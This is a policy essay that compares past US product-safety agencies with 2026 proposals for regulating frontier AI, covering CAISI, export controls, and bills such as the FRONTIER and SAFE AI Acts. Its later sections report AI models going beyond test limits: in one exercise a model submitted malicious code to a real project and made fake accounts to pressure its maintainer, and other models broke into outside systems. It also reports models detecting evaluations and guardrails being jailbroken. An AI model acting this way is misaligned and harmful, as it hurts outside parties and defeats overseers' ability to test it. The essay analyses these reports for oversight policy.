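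The Biologics Control Act of July 1902 made it illegal to sell vaccines and serums across state lines without a licence. FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002) explains that under the first regulations, makers had to renew their licences every year and let inspectors into their factories, and the government could suspend or revoke a licence. This was premarket approval, 36 years before Congress required even a safety review of other new drugs. The commercial makers wanted federal licensing because they hoped it would remove careless producers and discourage state and city health departments from competing with them. Congress had been quick to license a small industry that asked for it, so Cavers was probably right that it would not license a large and hostile drug industry in 1933.

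In 1902, Congress gave the job of enforcing the vaccine law to what was later called the Public Health Service, rather than to a new agency or to the Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the FDA. The Service's Hygienic Laboratory had been making diphtheria antitoxin since 1895 and had shown other producers how to make it. The law is therefore another case of strengthening an existing agency, but a different kind of agency, whose main business was medical research.

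The arrangement worked fairly well at first. Coleman credits the Service with potency standards, recall procedures and a system for approving each batch before sale, although the Act did not expressly provide for any of these. But the Act gave officials no clear power to refuse a licence for a product that did not work, so they interpreted it narrowly to limit the number of worthless products that carried a federal licence. Some years later they decided they did have that power, but they kept the narrow interpretation. Coleman thinks they had come to disdain regulatory work.

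The laboratory grew into the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large research organisation, and its vaccine regulators became one division of it. After 1962 the department's lawyers repeatedly told the division that it could apply the new effectiveness rule to vaccines. The division disagreed and asked for a new law. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had run the department in 1961, asked Congress's auditors to investigate.

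GAO's *Problems Involving The Effectiveness Of Vaccines* reported in 1972 that 75 of the division's 263 licensed products were, in its own director's judgment, not recognised as effective by most of the medical profession. All 75 were licensed before the 1962 law. The auditors also found that 130 of the 221 lots of influenza vaccine released from 1966 to 1968 had failed the potency standards. The division replied that it used its own tests to check whether manufacturers could test reliably, not to decide whether to release a lot.

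In 1969 the director explained why he was not asking for the power over effectiveness. Some people wanted to merge his division with the FDA, and he feared that a request would give them an excellent opportunity to try again.

They succeeded in July 1972, when the department moved the division to the FDA. According to the National Library of Medicine, the move was meant to resolve a tension between the division's roles as innovator and regulator. Two of its scientists had developed the first effective experimental vaccine against rubella, and in 1969 the division licensed a rubella vaccine.

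The FDA was slow to review its own old drugs, but it had started in 1966, while the NIH division was still arguing that it had no authority. Both were in the same department and had the same legal advice, so the difference seems to have been mainly that the FDA was more willing to act.

### Household products got a new commission

In the same year, Congress did found a new agency to deal with dangerous household products. A temporary commission it had set up to study these products reported in June 1970. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970), the record of a hearing on the report, incidents involving household products injured 20 million Americans a year and killed 30,000. The dangerous products included glass doors that broke into jagged pieces, vaporizers that scalded children, and furniture polish that looked and smelled like a soft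 drink.

Congress had no obvious agency to strengthen. Since 1953 it had passed separate laws on flammable fabrics, refrigerator doors, household poisons and toys, and had given them to various agencies (Kelman 1974, in *Regulation by the numbers*). The FDA had some of this work and by 1970 had a Bureau of Product Safety. But the temporary commission listed about 350 product categories with little or no regulation, and it complained of timid enforcement and small budgets where laws did exist.

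Its chairman, Arnold Elkind, told the senators that only an independent agency could spend all its time and money on safety, and that safety would get lost in a larger department. He called safety the easiest consumer problem to "shove under the rug", because most people expect accidents to happen to someone else. An independent agency would also be more visible to the public and to manufacturers. He expected it to cost $5 million in its first year and $10 million a year from the third, and to prevent about 15 per cent of the injuries and deaths.

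The senators liked the report but had doubts about the proposed agency. Warren Magnuson, the committee's chairman, said that independent agencies sometimes became captives of the industries they regulated. Elkind proposed that the new agency include a safety advocate, modelled on the Swedish ombudsman, to speak only for consumers. Norris Cotton, the senior Republican, warned that no agency could stand alone "out in the middle of the desert". In his experience, a new agency never took over all the work in its field, and the older agencies then asked for more staff to deal with the overlap. Elkind admitted that some boundaries were still unclear.

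The Senate tried to resolve the overlap by moving the FDA's work on the safety of food, drugs and cosmetics into the new agency, under a bill it passed in 1972 (S. 3419). Consumer advocates reported that the drug industry was lobbying the House to keep the FDA where it was. The Nixon administration also wanted the FDA to stay where it was, and asked for a 70 per cent increase in the FDA's budget, which Democrats saw as an attempt to prevent deeper reform. On 20 September the House replaced the Senate's text with its own and passed the bill by 319 votes to 50 (Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 588*).

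The *Consumer Product Safety Act*, which became law on 27 October 1972, created the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission could regulate nearly every household product, but not food, drugs, cosmetics, cars or cigarettes. Congress had considered breaking up the FDA but instead founded a new agency alongside it.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission began work in May 1973 and had issued only three safety standards under its own Act by June 1977. GAO's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Needs To Issue Safety Standards Faster* (1977) blamed poor information about injuries, poor guidance to the people writing the standards, and the lack of a method for setting priorities. An older agency might already have solved some of these problems. But the FDA took almost four years after the 1962 law to begin its review of old drugs, so a slow start does not prove that founding a new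 agency was a mistake.

The commission's independence proved less useful than Elkind hoped. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1987) found that independence had not protected the agency from political or economic pressure, and that long terms had not produced stable leadership. In 2025 President Trump fired three commissioners despite a law that allowed removal only for cause, and in July the Supreme Court let the firings stand while their lawsuits continued, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court permits firings at consumer product safety agency* (2025) reported. The White House also planned to abolish the commission and move its work to the health department, which would have largely reversed the 1972 decision. The National Consumers League led 158 advocates in opposing the plan.

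On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect the FTC's members from dismissal by the president. The ruling did not directly cover other commissions, but the law firm Covington's *The CPSC Under Presidential Control* (2026) says it supports the view that the product safety commissioners' protection is invalid too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can't protect the members of any commission that makes or enforces binding rules for private companies. The Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a larger majority for decisions, though such rules can also stop an agency from acting. A new commission can therefore still have its own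 budget and a single purpose, but it can no longer have much independence from the president.

### When each route makes sense

The four laws suggest some conditions that favour strengthening an existing agency:

- It already inspects or tests the product, and its staff know from experience where the law fails.
- Regulation is a main part of its work, and its leaders want the new powers.
- The law has to take effect quickly.
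- Any conflict with its parent department is one that a later move could fix.

Other conditions favour creating a new one:

- No agency covers most of the risk, or several agencies each cover a small part of it.
- The likeliest existing agency develops or promotes the product, or treats safety as a minor duty.
- Congress can wait several years for results and is willing to pay for a new staff.

Four American laws passed over seventy years are very weak evidence for a general rule. They are not independent, since the 1962 law built on the 1938 one and the vaccine regulators ended up inside the FDA. In 1938 the FDA had a field force, its leaders wanted more power, and Congress was in a hurry, so we cannot tell from that case which of these conditions mattered most. Nobody knows, also, how a drug commission founded that year would have performed.

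The lists are also based partly on what Congress chose, and Congress did not always compare the alternatives before choosing. In 1933, for example, the drafters began with instructions to leave the FDA where it was.

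## Is there an existing agency to strengthen for AI?

The US Department of Commerce has two offices that each do part of a regulator's job for frontier AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The department's export-control office made a company withdraw two models in June 2026, but it had no formal testing process to base that decision on. No law requires either office to review models before release. Some members of Congress want to give that task to CAISI or another existing body, and others want to create a new regulator.

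### What CAISI can and cannot do

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. Its official NIST page is now titled with its third name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes President Trump's campaign to get people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The initials CAISI are still in common use.

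NIST calls the centre the AI industry's main government contact for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its listed duties include no power to demand a model, fine a company or delay a release.

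Anthropic and OpenAI have given the centre early access to their models since 2024. But those agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the results, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The centre is also small, with an operating budget of $15 million according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The maximum federal salary is about $250,000, which the America First Policy Institute, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, calls a fraction of what private companies pay even average AI specialists. At that salary, CAISI's whole budget would cover about 60 people, with nothing left for computers.

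In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. The centre has at least begun to publish guidance again. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

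### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, officials must develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that specialises in communications and computer security, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

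The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days. This review comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so it may end well before the public release. Because the order covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be reviewed.

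The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the work mainly to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, and they need only consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find a danger, and that the order provides no new money.

One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create such a system, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried to do it by order alone.

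Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models in August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it. In November 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

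### How Commerce withdrew two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after a finding that people could bypass the models' safety guardrails. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which it uses to tell one company that it needs a licence to export a particular product, without first making a public rule.

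Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, probably because an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

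The AI policy newsletter Transformer called the decision arbitrary in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Officials had apparently acted on a report from Amazon about the safeguards rather than on a formal test or an agreed threshold for danger. Customers had already started using the models by then. The government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether it wanted to protect the public or punish the company.

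In 1937 the FDA could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because the product was not a true elixir. In 2026 Commerce also had to use a law that Congress had written for another purpose. But the FDA had evidence of deaths from a known poison, while Commerce had a report that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Agencies don't have to wait for deaths before acting, but a decision based on a forecast of harm needs a better test than the one Commerce used.

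### Licensing in practice

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. It restricted the release under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials had not yet finished the voluntary framework.

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That description is reasonable because, although a developer can legally refuse to show its model to the government, Commerce has already made one leading developer withdraw its best products, and few companies would risk a launch that officials opposed.

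A licensing law would protect companies better than this arrangement does. The 1938 drug law listed the grounds for refusing an application, set a deadline, and gave the maker a hearing and an appeal. The current framework's terms are secret, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review. The administration therefore has some of the power of premarket approval with few of the limits that Congress put on the FDA.

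In September, Trump also obtained promises from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The pact covers independent audits and internal controls and leaves the industry to regulate itself, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

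### Strengthening CAISI

Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI, so an administration can rename it, redirect it or close it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million, but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know how much the centre would need, FedScoop reports. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

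Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have a similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a broader draft law, includes text from it. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that text would have the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director, who would oversee assessments of American and foreign systems. A permanent testing centre would be harder for a president to close, but it could not stop a release with testing powers alone.

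*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines another proposal, under which developers would have to let CAISI evaluate a model before release. If CAISI did not finish by a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every new model.

The 1938 drug law had a similar deadline, but the FDA could refuse an application before the deadline passed. Under this framework, CAISI could not block a model even if it found a serious danger in time. Officials would still learn of the danger from the review. They could then ask the company to wait, or they could use export controls, as Commerce did in June. The framework also relies on developers' liability for severe harm. That gives a company a reason to take a bad result seriously, though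 a court could award damages only after the harm had happened.

The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI much more authority. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the bill in November. The outline includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stricter rules.

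A fuller draft followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three serious bills in Congress. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company increased its models' abilities and require a set level of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

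Hashim and colleagues object to the timetable, under which the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The new-drug clause of 1938 applied at once. Part of the delay is hard to avoid because CAISI, though it already tests models, would have to write standards, hire evaluators and place them in companies.

### Using the Energy Department

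Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chose a different existing body, the Department of Energy. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create an evaluation programme there. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit systems above a set threshold of computing power for government testing before putting them on the market. The bill has not become law.

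The Energy Department's laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, so they have secure computers, staff with security clearances, and experts on some of the weapons that a model might help someone build. The department could probably examine some dangers more thoroughly than CAISI, which runs only unclassified evaluations.

But the Department of Energy also develops and uses AI for its own research, so it would have a conflict of interest in overseeing the technology. A similar conflict existed at the Atomic Energy Commission, from which the department inherited much of its work. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress decided in 1974 to break it up and give regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI testing programme would also be a small part of a department with many other duties, as vaccine regulation was at the National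 Institutes of Health.

### Creating a new regulator

Ro Khanna, a California congressman, has proposed an independent AI agency, and Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon has proposed a regulator like the FDA. If Merkley's regulator had the FDA's current powers, a developer would have to submit evidence of safety and get approval before releasing a model. Neither proposal is among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues consider serious.

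The same is true of a proposed watchdog that the industry would fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would supervise. Its likely model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body funded by brokerage firms that writes and enforces rules for them under the SEC. Such a watchdog could pay more than federal salaries, but its supervisors at the SEC specialise in financial markets. It would also depend on the companies it policed, and the FDA's fees from drug companies have raised the same worry.

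Other bills would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed an office there in an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), which they introduced in December 2024. The bill died when that Congress ended two weeks later.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had more support. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Two days earlier, the public learned that OpenAI had lost control of an AI system, which then hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Obernolte told FedScoop that the incident made CAISI's work more urgent.

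An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would carry out the July version of the FRONTIER Act. That version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used for later substantial changes (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* warns that such thresholds alone cannot define danger. A company can stay just below the line, better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and modest extra training can make a finished model more capable. The article recommends using computing power only to choose which models to examine more closely.

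Developers would have to follow their own safety frameworks. Private "independent verification organizations", licensed by the government, would also assess the largest developers on a continuing basis. The bill-tracking service BillTrack50 reports that the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The July version would have overridden new state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

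The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the Great American AI Act. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident would not require actual harm, so the regulator could learn of some dangers before anyone was hurt. Congress's auditors would check each year whether the private assessors were still independent of the developers. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points to a flaw that the FDA's history suggests is serious, since the FDA had too few experts for the review of old drugs that followed the 1962 law.

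Private assessors could help an AI regulator the way the National Academy of Sciences' specialists helped the FDA with that review. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers. A government team might test their models faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the July bill to two committees. Trahan has since revised it, and the new version does not override stronger state laws. It still relies on private assessors and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan has said the two are still in talks.

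Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would require developers to get premarket approval for advanced models from a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Private verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect put the administration's current approach into law.

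Anthropic has also circulated a bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that section. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary issue an emergency order.

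Anthropic's approach puts the burden of proof on the government, as the 1906 drug law did. An official who had good reason to worry about a model, but could not yet show that catastrophe was imminent, would have to let the company release it. One argument for this approach is constitutional. If courts decide that the First Amendment protects AI software or its outputs, the government would probably have to justify each refusal, decide quickly and accept court review. Congress might then be unable to make AI developers prove safety as drug makers must.

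The table compares the main proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Responsible body | Power to stop a release | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory CAISI review | CAISI | None | CAISI's own evaluation | Policy proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary could block a dangerous model | Government tests against federal standards | Discussion draft |
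| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | No sale before testing | Government tests | Introduced in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | New office in Commerce | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Developers' frameworks, with private assessments of the largest developers | In committee; since revised |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | No release without approval | Private assessments | Introduced on 3 December |
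| Anthropic's bill | The government, through the courts | Only if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Outside evaluations | Under revision |

Senate negotiators have also discussed giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that their draft would override state laws. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October. They look to a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

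Any bill from this Congress that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the next Congress. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties.

### Does CAISI resemble the FDA of 1937?

In 1937 the FDA had a national law to enforce, a large field force, and a head who campaigned openly for more power. It could also ask federal courts to condemn illegal goods. CAISI has no statute to enforce, no power to seize or suspend anything, and no permanent leader. Because its staff report to the White House, it is also in a poor position to tell Congress what is wrong with the current system.

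CAISI is more like the Bureau of Chemistry around 1900, a laboratory with useful skills and no general law to enforce. Congress strengthened the Bureau in 1906 but added a safety review for new drugs only 32 years later, after a disaster. The Bureau's history shows that a laboratory can become a regulator, but it gives little reason to expect the change to be quick.

CAISI is ahead of the FDA of 1937 in one respect, because it has examined models before release since 2024. The FDA developed its methods for reviewing new drugs only after Congress required the reviews. CAISI would also need far fewer inspectors, because it would watch a handful of developers rather than thousands of drugstores. The June withdrawal needed no search, since people reached the models over the internet and Anthropic could switch them off. Switching off access would not work for a model whose files people had already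 downloaded.

CAISI lacks enforcement powers that another part of the Commerce Department already has. The department's export-control office issues licences, investigates violations and can act within a day. If Congress let the Commerce Secretary block a model based on CAISI's tests, it would combine the testing and enforcement that the department already does. The SAFE AI Act comes close to this design.

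### The case for building on CAISI

Speed is the best argument for giving the work to CAISI. Its staff already know the developers and have tested their models, while a new agency would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists. The Consumer Product Safety Commission took four years to issue its first three standards under the law that created it. Frontier developers would release many models in that time.

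CAISI's place in the Commerce Department creates a conflict of interest that might be fixable. The department exists largely to help American business, and NIST says CAISI's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Congress could strengthen CAISI now and move it out of the department later, as the government moved the FDA out of the Department of Agriculture in 1940.

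CAISI's culture would be harder to change. NIST writes voluntary standards, and its scientists did not join it to punish companies. They might be reluctant to use new powers, as the vaccine regulators at the National Institutes of Health were, unless Congress gave CAISI a clear duty to act, leaders who wanted to carry it out, and much more than $15 million a year.

Some critics would leave CAISI as it is. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that companies already submit to CAISI's tests and could agree, without a new law, to share any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. It also warns that a mandatory checkpoint would "inevitably become a tool of political power". The June withdrawal supports that warning but weakens the case for leaving CAISI unchanged, because the government stopped two models even though no law required such a checkpoint.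 A statute with published grounds, deadlines and appeals could restrain officials as well as companies.

### The case for a new agency

The conditions that favoured a new commission for household products in 1972 partly apply to AI. Several agencies each do part of the work. CAISI runs unclassified tests, the NSA sets the classified threshold, the export-control office can restrict a model, and the Treasury has a leading role in the voluntary framework. None has frontier AI safety as its main legal duty. A new agency could combine the work and would have no separate duty to promote the industry.

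CAISI's small size also weakens the argument for strengthening it rather than creating a new agency. In 1938 a new drug agency would have had to duplicate the FDA's field force, which was spread across the country. A new AI agency could absorb all of CAISI and would still have to hire most of its staff, but so would an enlarged CAISI. Congress could let either body pay more than ordinary federal salaries, but it might grant this more readily to a new agency than to one office in a large laboratory.

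A new agency would probably be less independent than its supporters hope. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president who disliked its decisions could probably replace its leaders.

Overlap would be another problem. The NSA would keep its classified work and Commerce its export controls, so a company could satisfy the new agency and still receive a letter like the one Anthropic got in June. Congress could prevent this only by stating which body has the final say over a release, and it would have to do the same if it strengthened CAISI instead.

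## Would review before release work for AI as it does for drugs?

Congress could give any of these bodies the power to approve frontier models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. Whether that would make AI safer depends mostly on whether a regulator can test and control a model as it does a drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines this question in detail.

Under approval regulation, a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A regulator with both powers can insist on good experiments because the company needs the results for approval. The company also has a reason to be honest about one drug, since it will want approval for another later. In AI, CAISI can test models but not block them, and in June the Commerce Department blocked two models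 without a formal test.

Carpenter and Ezell describe several conditions that make the system work for drugs:

- The regulator can tell what the product is.
- It knows which companies make the product.
- Tests can identify and measure the main risks.
- The regulator can see whether a company has done the tests.
- Companies cannot easily develop or sell a product in secret.
- The industry is small enough to watch, and doctors, insurers and other professionals help to police it.

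In 2024 they doubted that frontier AI met these conditions, but they thought it might later.

### Which product, and whose?

The FDA approves a particular molecule. Every patient who takes it gets the same substance, so researchers can pool the results from thousands of people. After an AI model is tested, a developer or customer can train it further or connect it to software that lets it act with less supervision, and either change can make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell asked when a modified model becomes a new product, and how far a test of one version applies to the next.

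When Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in July 2026, it had new guardrails and passed more requests to weaker models, according to Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute. Anthropic had also released Mythos 5.1 by early September and Mythos 5.2 by mid-November. A regulator would have had to decide which of these changes needed a new review. The 1938 Act dealt with a simpler version of this problem by counting an old drug in a new solvent as a new drug. A chemist can list what is in a drug, but a small amount of extra training can change a model's abilities in ways that nobody notices at first.

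The makers are easier to identify, because training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies do it. Carpenter and Ezell warned that cheaper methods could bring in many smaller developers, who would be less able to run and document thorough tests. They also noted that the company using a model is often not the one that built it. A bank that adapts a model for its own customers may change the risks without having the staff or information to test them.

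### Can anyone measure the danger?

A test on a few rats would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous. The test would have been cheap and its result easy to read. Drug regulators also know where to look for most kinds of harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have standard ways to detect liver damage and estimate how often it will occur.

Carpenter and Ezell doubted that AI tests could produce such estimates. They cited the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. With AI, people may not even be able to list the events. In "red teaming", testers attack a model to find its flaws, but they can only try the attacks and situations they think of. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis had the same weakness. They did not include a large enough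 fall in house prices.

Some AI tests now give useful numbers. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, measures how long its testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, or about 40-fold. A regulator could set a minimum time and reject models that fell below it. But the testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried.

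It is harder to test what a model will choose to do. In one of the AI Security Institute's exercises, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had given it internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

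Anthropic had meanwhile searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought its models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents in which a model had broken into other organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a regulator who ran 1,000 tests would have about one chance in fifty of seeing any incident. In the British exercise, models misbehaved in about one run in five. The two figures cover different models and kinds of misconduct, but they suggest that the result depends heavily on how testers set up the exercise. There is no agreement on which set-up a regulator should use.

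### Tests that the model recognises

Unlike a rat in a drug experiment, an AI model may work out that it is being tested. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before release, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would. Anthropic therefore also looked for signs inside the model that the suspicion had affected a real choice. It found them in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for another of its models, Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse,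 or by how much.

Approval depends on using a sample to predict what will happen later. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate is very probably below one in 1,000, provided that later patients resemble those in the trial. Running 3,000 tests of an AI model without a failure would support the same limit on its failure rate only if the model behaved the same way when it did not detect a test.

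Drug researchers use placebos so that patients don't know who is getting the new drug. AI testers could similarly try to make their tests look like ordinary work, or they could read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is behaving well only because someone is watching. Reading the reasoning may be getting less reliable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than expected.

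### Tests and harms out of sight

Drug companies test their products in hospitals and clinics, where many outsiders can see that a trial is taking place. An AI developer can test a model privately or skip a test. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic had bypassed the British testers for the first time. An approval law could prevent that by denying approval to any company that skipped a required test.

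It would be harder to make sure that a company reported everything, partly because the company may not know. Anthropic's search for incidents missed some transcripts. While gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Drug regulators also lose track of some tests, especially after they approve a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

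A developer would struggle to hide the training of a frontier model, because it uses large data centres and a lot of electricity. Smaller changes to a finished model are much easier to hide. Foreign developers could also ignore an American refusal to approve a model, so Carpenter and Ezell think international coordination would matter more for AI than for drugs. They note, however, that weaker rules abroad do not always lower standards. Europe used to have looser drug rules than the United States, and it moved towards the American ones.

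An AI model can also cause harm before its release. A rejected drug is unlikely to hurt anyone while it sits on a company's shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model, or the company could use it internally. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said in remarks carried by the advocacy group Encode that barriers to release would do nothing about internal use. They would also lengthen the time when only the company can examine its most advanced models.

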